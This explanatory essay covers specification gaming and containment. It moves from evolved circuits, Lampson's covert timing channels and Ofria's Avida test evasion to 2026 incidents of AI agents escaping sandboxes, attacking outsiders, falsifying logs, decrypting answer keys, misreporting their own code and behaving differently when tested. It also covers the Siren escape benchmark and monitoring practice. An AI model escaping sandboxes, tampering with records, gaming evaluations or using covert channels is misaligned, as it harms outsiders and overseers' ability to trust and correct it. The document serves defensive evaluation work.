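To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the output of one cell after another constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one such cell constant seriously disrupted the circuit, while doing the same to others caused small delays or unwanted pulses. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic effects.

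The chip's temperature varied by about 10°C during evolution, and Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output was briefly wrong from time to time. This is less sensitivity to temperature than Lehman and colleagues describe. They write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of one particular chip.

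The circuit also did about 7% worse in a different corner of the same chip. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution in that corner restored perfect performance. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

Later work found much stronger dependence on a single chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit on a modern chip to produce pulses at a set frequency and then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. It gave no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Even a simple oscillator they designed by hand varied in speed by up to 6% across four chips. Such differences can cause an evolved circuit that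 relies on exact delays to fail.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell's experiments used a board of ten transistors joined by programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded.

Some other circuits did not oscillate steadily but scored well by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch allowed the circuit to respond to very weak signals.

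The scoring made this possible in two ways. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to give some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. The equipment also measured each circuit for only two thousandths of a second, and in that time the radio signals were steady enough to look like oscillation. An oscilloscope, which displays a signal as it changes, showed that the frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

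Some of Layzell's earlier circuits used the oscilloscope as a path for current to reach 0 volts, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off.

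So a good score on real hardware may depend on other equipment in the room. Testing the winning circuit in another room with different instruments would expose many of these dependencies. Shielding the experiment would block most radio signals, but it would not prevent a measuring instrument that has to touch the circuit from affecting it.

### A disabled gripper

Physical effects can also restore an ability that researchers thought they had removed. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which evolution searched for ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The arm normally picked the box up with its gripper. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, evolution found movements that struck the box against the gripper and forced its fingers open.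 The fingers then held the box firmly, so the arm could carry it to many places.

The account does not make clear whether this arm was real or simulated, but the mistake is possible with either. Disabling the gripper's own movement did not stop an outside force from moving its fingers. The researchers could have removed the gripper or locked the fingers so that no collision could open them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

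The radio circuits took in signals through a path nobody had designed. For a sandbox, the greater worry is usually that a program will send information out through such a path. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The confinement problem is to ensure that the program cannot pass the data to anyone except the customer. Such a leak is hard to detect because, unlike a calculation error, which produces wrong results, it usually leaves no sign.

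Lampson divides the paths into three kinds. The program can put data in storage that the program's owner can read, such as a file. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, which was never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

Suppose a program calculates hard for one second to send a 1 and pauses for one second to send a 0. A second program on the same computer can read the bits by timing its own work. A 128-bit secret key would take about two minutes to send. Other users' activity would garble some bits, but even if the program repeated each one ten times, sending the key would take about 21 minutes. Lampson points out that with a suitable code, any effect on the computer's speed, however small, is enough to get the message through, though it may take very long.

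Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* calls this kind of channel a timing channel, because the information lies in when something happens, and lists power consumption as another covert channel. Tierra's tping function similarly revealed when volunteers were busy, though nobody was deliberately sending a message.

The strictest remedy is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considers this "quite impractical", because even reading a disk or sharing a processor involves the operating system. He would instead let the customer decide what each channel shows. The operating system could then slow the program down or add pointless disk reads to keep the visible load at the chosen level. This may use a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can tolerate a small leak may prefer to limit its rate. If a sandbox reports only pass or fail, and always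 after exactly one minute, each report can carry at most one bit. These remedies work only for channels that somebody has identified, and Lampson doubts that any rigorous method can find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

### What remains after the cables are gone

Removing a computer's network card and cables closes the connections its designers built in, but the computer still draws power, gives off heat and emits radio waves. These vary with the work it is doing, because computing moves electric charge. In Layzell's laboratory, a few transistors and some tracks on a circuit board picked up signals from computers that were not meant to broadcast anything. Shielding, power filters and distance make such leaks weaker, slower and harder to receive, but may not eliminate them.

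None of the evolved circuits leaked anything harmful. Thompson's circuit used an effect inside its own chip, the evolved radio received signals from outside, and neither had any private data to reveal. A harmful leak would require a program that holds a secret and varies something physical in step with it, and someone close enough to measure and decode the changes. The two experiments are good evidence that evolution will use an unplanned physical path when doing so raises the score, but they do not show that it will use one to send out secrets.

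Selection would favour sending information only if the score depended on somebody receiving it, which can happen when candidates work together. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sara Mitri and colleagues in which small robots earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison. Under conditions that should favour altruism, the robots evolved to use their blue lights to signal where the food was. The researchers had supplied those lights as a possible means of communication. Programs that run side by side could in principle signal to each other by varying the load on a shared processor, if each one's score depended on the others. Running them on separate computers would remove that channel.

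A language model may have learned about covert channels from its training data and can plan to use one, without needing selection to discover it. In the 2026 incidents, agents got out through ordinary network connections, which carry far more data than heat or processor load. It therefore makes sense to close those connections first, and to worry about physical signals mainly when the sandbox holds valuable secrets and an outsider could place a receiver nearby.

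## Checking the sandbox before a run and watching it during one

Closing a network connection helps only if somebody checks that it is closed. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed for months that their test machines had no internet access. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, lists similar incidents from 2026 and finds that in most of them the agent used network access that somebody had granted or left open by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. A short test before a run can find an open connection, but finding faults that appear only during the run requires monitoring.

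### Before the run

The security policy already lists what a candidate must not be able to do, so it can double as a list of things to try. A reasonable order is:

1. Run a test program inside the sandbox that attempts every forbidden action, such as opening a file on the host, changing the scoring code, exceeding the memory limit and contacting an outside address.
2. Confirm the state of the network from outside, without relying on the partner or supplier that built the environment.
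3. Start recording on a system that the candidates cannot reach.
4. Write down the conditions for stopping the run and for restarting it.
5. Name the person whom the monitor will call, and a deputy, and give both the authority to stop the run.

The test program should start exactly as a candidate would, with the same permissions. A failed attempt to reach an outside website proves little on its own, because the site may be down. A better test is to set up a server, confirm that an ordinary computer can reach it, and then try from the sandbox. The program should also try the permitted actions, because an agent that can't get a file it needs may look for a way out.

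Such a program tries only what its developers thought of, so a model may find a gap they missed, as one did in UK AISI's test of container escapes.

Anthropic says that validating every internet access path before its tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. This includes indirect paths. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection, so they would have passed a test that only tried to open a web page. The tester needs a list of all the services the sandbox can contact, and of everything those services can contact in turn. Asking the supplier is not enough, because a supplier can be wrong without knowing it.

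### Recording and stopping

Logs kept inside the sandbox are unreliable because candidates may change them. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers of its own tool use, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified records. A logger outside the sandbox should record every connection attempt and each candidate's resource use, code, parents and score.

Strong isolation makes it harder to record what an agent does, as Claude Cowork's corporate customers found. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes this is not the same as live monitoring. Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. If a malicious document tricks an agent into sending data through an account it is allowed to use, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it.

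Someone also has to read the records, ideally sooner than Anthropic read those from its January incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's widest search of its transcripts began with a simple filter for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. An evaluator could run a similar filter during the test, while there is still time to intervene.

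Honeytokens are decoys, such as fake passwords, that no task requires. They produce few false alarms because an attempt to use one is strong evidence that an agent has gone beyond its task. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines them with inference hooks, code attached to the running of the model, to detect such agents and stop them. Anthropic's staff had already used a similar method after discussing a working malicious prompt on the company's Slack. When somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, they added a marker string that would show if an agent picked up the prompt. Decoys can't detect an agent that leaves the sandbox by a route where none have been placed.

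Stop conditions should be specific enough that staff have little to judge during the run. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, and a written rule to stop at that point would have ended the run six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Other good conditions are the use of a decoy, a change to the evaluator's files, and any failure of the recorder. If a candidate exceeds its time limit, only that candidate needs to be stopped, but an open network path should stop the whole run because other candidates may share it. The run should restart only after somebody has explained the cause and the test program has passed again.

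Collab365 Spaces' *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* recommends writing a single page that lists the permitted targets, the person who can stop the run, evidence that somebody has checked the sandbox, and contact details for the supplier and the cloud provider. After Anthropic found its first three cases in July, it took three days to notify the companies involved.

### Warning signs

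The signs below can all have harmless causes, so the last column gives something to check before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Harmless cause | Worrying cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump to a perfect score | A breakthrough, or an easy problem | A faulty evaluator, or answers within the candidate's reach | Whether the score holds in a fresh sandbox with a second evaluator |
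| Many identical solutions | A good candidate has taken over the population | An exploit has spread, or candidates have copied one source | Whether the solutions share an ancestor |
| Missing files | A clean-up program or a full disk | A candidate deleted them | Which process deleted them, and which scores came afterwards |
| Odd traffic | Automatic software updates | An open path, or candidates exchanging messages | Which sandbox sent it, and where |
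| Falling resource use | More efficient code | Candidates that crash early, sleep or skip the work | Whether the output is still complete |

Warning signs are more informative together. An exploit that spreads by inheritance takes several generations to fill a large population. If nearly all of 1,000 unrelated candidates reach perfect scores within one generation, inheritance can't explain it, and the fault is probably in the evaluator or in files that the candidates share. The obvious first check is for missing target files.

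An alarm based on the score alone would not work, because a successful exploit and a real solution can get the same score. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Answers found this way are correct, so they score as well as answers the model worked out itself. If one candidate in 1,000 solves a task, another one in 1,000 exploits the evaluator, and both score 100, then half of the perfect scores are false and no threshold can separate them from the real ones.

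An upper limit on the score can catch impossible results, as in the circle-packing runs, where the researchers derived the limit from geometry. An alarm always needs information from outside the score, such as this limit or a record of which files the candidate opened.

The alarm also becomes less reliable if it influences selection, because when flagged candidates cannot become parents, selection favours exploits that the alarm misses. Excluding known cheats is still sensible, but evaluators should keep at least one check whose result the optimiser never receives.

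### How evaluators changed their practice after July 2026

Anthropic changed how it runs its hacking tests after stopping them in July. According to Collab365 Spaces, it now uses hardened sandboxes with no internet access, gives instructions that state what is in scope, and checks the sandbox for ways out before each run. A live monitor can block an action, end the run and alert a person. Kelly, on the website of the software company Waxell, reports that Anthropic also asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to written security practices.

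General security work did not catch the open connection in Irregular's tests, which went unnoticed until late July. Kelly notes that Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort in early April that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

AISI has also stopped providing internet access as standard in its hacking tests, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in July, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic may have gone further and turned off internet access for all its internal evaluations, after agents had, among other things, submitted a real tip to the Philadelphia police. The source for this is a commentary by claudenews, *Anthropic's sandbox just touched the real internet* (2026), which is weak evidence for such a broad change.

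The new measures cover different failures. A check before the run would miss an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's package store. A live monitor might catch agents using such a flaw if it examined each action before it ran. A monitor that only reads logs can at best prevent the next step. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online at all if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits.

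Removing internet access may also make a test understate what an agent could do in real life, because the agent can't download tools it would normally use. Anthropic has asked other developers to discuss how much realism is worth the risk.

### Siren

Because evaluators may miss a gap in a sandbox, they also need to know how often a model will use one. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something that would help with the task outside (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before deployment.

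Anthropic's Siren test uses 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines. The agent is given an ordinary software development or operations task. The lure may be a password, a file or what looks like an internet service. Some instructions add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but none permits the agent to leave. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model takes the same test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), quoting a WIRED article, adds that each weakened sandbox runs inside a second one with no outside connection.

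According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), Anthropic measures three things: whether an agent accesses, or tries to access, anything outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use is misaligned. The use is misaligned if the agent had no reasonable authority for it or, in Faisal's wording, if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it.

Suppose an agent has to repair a failed backup, and a fault in the sandbox exposes a folder on the host. If the agent lists the folder's contents, it has reached outside the sandbox. If it reads the backup program's error log there to diagnose the failure, it has used outside material, though perhaps within a fair reading of its task. Logging in with an administrator's password from the same folder would be misaligned.

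Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards its products normally include. The four newer models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6–1.6%. The older models had much higher rates, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

### Reconciling the published rates

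Anthropic has also published rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. According to Faisal's account, these come from a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios and count how often a model used outside material, whether or not the use was misaligned. This explains why 3.1% is far below the 21% in Siren's results but well above most of the misaligned-use range.

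| What the rate counts | Test | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | Siren | At least 25.8% | 21–32% |
| Using outside material | Separate evaluation | 39% | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 5.1% (Sonnet 5.5) |
| Misaligned use | Siren | 25.8% | 0.6–1.6% |

The first entry for Mythos 5 follows from the definitions, because a model has to reach outside before it can misuse anything there. As expected, the rate of use is below the rate of reaching outside for the newer models and above the rate of misaligned use for all of them. But the two tests use different scenarios, so subtracting one rate from another would not give a meaningful number. For example, we can't conclude that exactly 13.2% of Mythos 5's runs involved acceptable use.

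One headline could therefore accurately report that newer Claude models "escape" in a third of cases, and another that they do so in 3%. The higher figure is relevant to a designer when anything outside the sandbox is sensitive, since just reading a private file may do harm. The lower figure, for misaligned use, is better evidence of the model's judgement.

### What reduced the attempts

Anthropic tried several changes to the instructions and the tools. Some results are in percentage points and others are relative changes. For example, a fall from 30% to 3% is 27 percentage points, or 90% in relative terms.

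| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by 6 points at most |
| Removing text that grants broad authority over the machine, or that demands a thorough search | 23–26 points lower in five of the six models |
| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules | 68–96% lower |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses | 7–33 points lower |
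| Combining the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Down to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

Deadlines had surprisingly little effect, given that pressure is the usual explanation for people cutting corners. The wording of the task had far more influence. A programmer might well tell an agent that it has full control of a machine and should look everywhere, without meaning to include the host. The newer models reached outside the sandbox in at most 32% of scenarios, so a drop of 23 points would remove most of their attempts.

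One of the six rules requires the agent to stop and say so when it was not given something the task needs. According to 杨, the newer models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer with the rules in place. The rate fell by roughly 90% or more for each of them, so the smallest reduction, 68%, must belong to an older model.

The reporting tool gives an agent an option besides exploiting a weakness or abandoning its task. None of OpenAI's agents alerted a human, although a few considered it. Siren does not show that a reporting tool would have changed this, but adding one takes little work.

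Auto mode is the automatic check that decides whether Claude's actions may run. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that it blocked the first command to read or fetch the restricted material in 96–100% of the misaligned cases. Anthropic's earlier figures had auto mode catching only 83% of overstepping actions, but the two results are hard to compare. Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it, which may have inflated the result. The test also replayed recorded actions, so it did not test whether a blocked agent would have tried another way.

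With all three measures together, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Zero cases in 1,700 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. Siren's scenarios are not independent because they share 26 sandboxes, so the uncertainty is larger.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary work?

Anthropic warns against reading the rates as real-world frequencies. Every Siren scenario has a way out and something useful beyond it, whereas most ordinary runs have neither. If one ordinary run in 1,000 had both, a model that misused such opportunities 1% of the time would do so in one run in 100,000. A company with 100 million runs would still have about 1,000 cases.

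The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because every model faced the same scenarios and the separate evaluation found a similar improvement. But Anthropic does not know exactly why the newer models did better. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, told WIRED that the company had added training on respecting boundaries, which could be a major reason. If that training resembled Siren's scenarios, some of the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar ones. Siren's routine tasks are also a poor guide to hacking tests, where the agent's task is to attack something.

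A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published little about how such suspicions change Mythos 5.2's behaviour. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes a scenario is real; if so, Siren overstates the danger.

In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is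 real. Invalid justifications also make monitoring harder, because someone reading the agent's reasoning may accept them.

### Rules and barriers

A security engineer may object that telling a model to stay in its sandbox is not containment. Anthropic agrees that instructions and training affect only what a model tends to do, not what it can do. ExploitGym's rules did not restrain hundreds of OpenAI's agents. A written rule also gives no protection when an attacker's hidden instructions persuade the agent to ignore it.

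Fewer attempts to reach outside the sandbox mean fewer accidents when a barrier has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose that 10,000 runs share such a flaw and that agents try to reach outside in a quarter of them. A rule only a few sentences long that prevents 96% of these attempts reduces the number from 2,500 to 100. This is a large benefit, but 100 attempts are still enough to cause a serious incident. Staff could investigate 100 alerts one by one, but they would probably start ignoring 2,500, much as Claude Code's users came to approve nearly every request.

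Siren compares agents with and without rules only in sandboxes that Anthropic weakened on purpose. Without a sound sandbox for comparison, the test cannot support Faisal's stronger conclusion that plainly stated rules "do more than any wall". Anthropic says that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws.

Rules also work only on something that can read them. They may influence a language model that writes candidate programs, but not the programs once they are running. When random edits produce the candidates, as in GenProg, nothing reads the rules, so the evaluator has to rely on barriers and monitoring alone.

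## Testing a candidate before it is let out

Besides using barriers and monitoring, an evaluator can test each candidate on its own and release only those that pass, whether into a population of other candidates, onto a real robot or to customers. The method depends on candidates behaving the same way in the test as they will after release. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, found that evolution can produce candidates that behave differently in the test, even when they are simple programs that cannot plan.

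### Ofria's experiment

In Avida, where each organism runs on its own simulated computer, an organism that performs certain tasks executes its code faster and so replicates faster. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. One way is to become robust, so that fewer mutations do harm, but organisms that were getting better at tasks made this effect hard to measure. Lehman and colleagues describe how he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication:

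1. Avida paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise the mutant joined the population.

Replication rates should then never have risen. They stayed level at first but later began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave organisms the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no replication and let them into the population, where they replicated faster than their ancestors.

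Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task in the population.

The fix that finally worked was to measure replication rates in the population itself. Avida tracked these rates along each line of descent and immediately deleted any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Because the test now took place under ordinary living conditions, organisms could no longer evolve to behave differently when tested.

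### How selection produced this without intent

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals that play dead in front of a predator. Avida organisms don't know they are being tested, but selection can still produce this behavior. Suppose a mutation happens to make an organism halt when it receives certain numbers. Those numbers rarely come up in the population, so the mutation does almost no harm there. They come up every time in the test, so the organism halts and passes, because Avida deletes only mutants that replicate too fast.

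Any later mutation that speeds up this organism's descendants will also pass the test, because they halt during it too. Avida deletes an ordinary organism with the same mutation, so after enough generations the fast replicators in the population are the ones that halt in the test. If Avida compared each mutant with its parent's result in the same test, it would also have deleted any mutant that lost the halting behavior, because that mutant would have appeared to replicate faster than its parent.

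The test had two weaknesses besides its fixed inputs. It treated an organism that did not replicate at all as harmless, although such an organism could never have survived in the population. A check for suspiciously slow replication would have caught the first trick. Avida also ran the test only when a mutation occurred, so an organism that passed once could fill the population with exact copies that were never tested.

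### How many tests it takes

Running the random test several times would have caught more of the part-time performers. If a candidate shows a behaviour with probability q in each test, and the tests are independent, it gets through n of them unnoticed with probability

(1 − q)^n

This is the formula for finding a flaw in a sandbox, except that the evaluator is now the one searching.

| Chance of showing the behaviour in one test (q) | Chance that five tests miss it | Tests needed to catch it with 95% confidence |
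|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

If a rare behaviour appears in a fraction q of tests, an evaluator needs about 3/q independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. UK AISI tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage that was already under way. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Mythos Preview 7%, while Opus 4.7 never did. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, an evaluator needs 99 tests at a 3% rate and 42 at 7%.

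Repeated tests are less effective against a whole population. If 1,000 mutants each perform a forbidden task half the time, testing each one five times will still miss about 31 of them, and in Ofria's setup a single one could be enough to defeat the screening.

Selection also responds to the number of tests. Suppose that a mutant's chance of spreading, once it has passed, is proportional to how often it performs the task. Its overall chance of success is then proportional to

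q(1 − q)^n

which is largest when q = 1/(n + 1). With one test, the most successful mutant performs the task half the time, as in Lehman and colleagues' example. With five tests it does so one time in six, and with 59 tests one time in sixty. Even then, such a mutant passes all 59 tests about 37% of the time. Adding tests therefore makes the forbidden behaviour rarer without eliminating it. That may be good enough for a behaviour whose harm adds up gradually, such as wasting processor time, but not for one that does serious damage the first time.

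The formula fails if the tests are not independent. Running 59 tests on the organisms that recognised Ofria's fixed inputs would have been no better than running one, because the organisms would have halted in all of them. More tests also don't help when a behaviour depends on something that every test lacks, such as a certain date or a real customer's name. UK AISI's percentages raise a similar problem. If a model always continues the sabotage in 7% of scenarios and never in the rest, running one scenario 42 times reveals no more than running it once, so the evaluator needs 42 different scenarios.

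If a candidate can recognise tests, q is also smaller in testing than in use. A candidate that misbehaves half the time in use, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 5% of tests. An evaluator who planned for five tests would then need 59. If the candidate recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

### Models that consider whether they are in a test

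Current language models often consider whether they are being tested. In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether the model acted on the suspicion that it was being tested, beyond just considering it. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. cheema reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema finds Anthropic's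 account confusingly worded and the results incomplete, so the 43% is hard to interpret.

Reading what a model writes will not reveal all of this awareness. Anthropic described its rates in the earlier Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

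There is some evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a task with a planted shortcut to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with more safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. To have a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once, an evaluator would need 8 independent tests at the 34% rate and 42 at the 7% rate.

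Across all the planted-shortcut tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. However, it did exploit an accidental flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly got better at avoiding recognisable traps. This would closely resemble Ofria's first result. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the 34% and 7% come from one environment.

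### How far the comparison with Avida goes

With both Avida and language models, a pass shows only how a candidate behaves under test conditions. The mechanism may also be the same. If a developer retrains a model or discards versions until one passes, the procedure selects for passing, whether the model has improved or has only become better at recognizing tests. Using a fixed set of scenarios, such as Siren's, in training would repeat Ofria's first mistake.

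Language models are harder to test than Avida's organisms. The organisms responded to a particular test only after many generations of exposure to it, but a language model may recognise a test it has never encountered, because its training data includes descriptions of tests. Ofria also controlled both environments and could give them the same distribution of inputs, whereas no developer can reproduce everything that millions of users will ask a language model for.

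Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Avida, organisms that responded to the test always looked safer than they were, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks on people by claiming they were simulated. A test may therefore overstate the danger from one model and understate it from another. UK AISI's figure of 96% does not show whether testing overstates or understates the danger from Mythos 5.2.

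Finally, a language model might deliberately behave differently during tests, as Avida's organisms did without intent. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests may try to appear harmless until it is deployed. Neither the 96% nor the 43% is evidence of such a plan. Ofria's experiment shows that behaviour can differ between test and use without a plan, so it is hard to infer intent from the difference alone. Even a developer who could rule out intent would still have to worry about the difference.

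In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic accepts that the model may notice tests but asks it to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this reliably, recognising a test would not affect the results. Developers could check for this by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did.

### Inspecting the result itself

An evaluator can also examine how a candidate works, which may reveal behaviour that no test triggered. Evolved programs are hard to read because they contain so much code that does nothing, so the first step is to cut them down, as GenProg does with its repairs. If a repair consists of 12 edits, a tool can undo them one at a time, rerun the tests after each, and restore an edit only if a test fails. If only three edits are needed, the repair is much easier for a programmer to judge.

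Cutting edits from a repair is only as safe as the tests used to decide which edits stay. It may keep an edit that disables an untested feature, as in GenProg's PHP repair, and it will remove one that protected users in a case the tests don't cover. The method also assumes that the parts interact only in ways the designer knows about, but on Thompson's chip some cells affected the output without being connected to it.

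A candidate's structure can sometimes expose an exploit. The neural networks that ate every second object instead of learning which were poisonous had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor data, which prompted the researchers to look more closely. A specialist may also notice problems that the score misses. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that was twice as good as designs previously thought optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The maps scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data would accept them.

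Inspectors should read a candidate's code, not just its description of the code. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader look wrong. A closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code, and that the real numbers materially changed what its solution did.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, which no practical series of tests can do. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. For a short evolved program, a proof may establish that it always stops or never writes outside its own memory. But somebody has to choose which property to prove, and that property may be too weak. For example, a sorting program could be proved to always give output in order, but the same is true of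 GenProg's program that returned an empty list.

Nobody can prove much about a large language model in this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. When the task allows it, the model can instead write a small program, and the developer can prove the properties that matter and release only the program.

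### Releasing in stages

Ofria's final fix let organisms into the population, then removed any that replicated too fast. This was safe because an organism that briefly replicated too fast did no damage. When a failure could do more harm, a developer can limit how many people or systems a new candidate affects at first, watch how it behaves, and keep the old version ready.

Suppose a program fails once in 10,000 uses and customers use it a million times a day. A thousand tests before release have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If the developer sends 1% of the traffic to the new program, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days. In those three days the program would fail about three times, compared with 300 if everyone had switched at once. This assumes that somebody notices the failures and that the first users resemble the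 rest. If the first users are cautious volunteers, they may never use the feature that fails.

An AI model's first users are usually the developer's own staff. This internal use is not necessarily safe, because employees may give the model access to code and computers that customers cannot. Anthropic's August report argues that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. Anthropic therefore also reviews models before internal deployment.

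Outsiders can also test a model before its release. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November. METR focused on whether the model could speed up AI research, which concerns its ability rather than how it behaves. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR tested one snapshot of the model, so its results apply to the released version only if the two behave alike. Retraining the model or changing its safeguards after a test makes that less certain.

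Developers can also vary access by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Such a restriction mainly limits what people can do with the model. It protects less against a model that misbehaves on its own, since an approved organisation may give it the most sensitive work.

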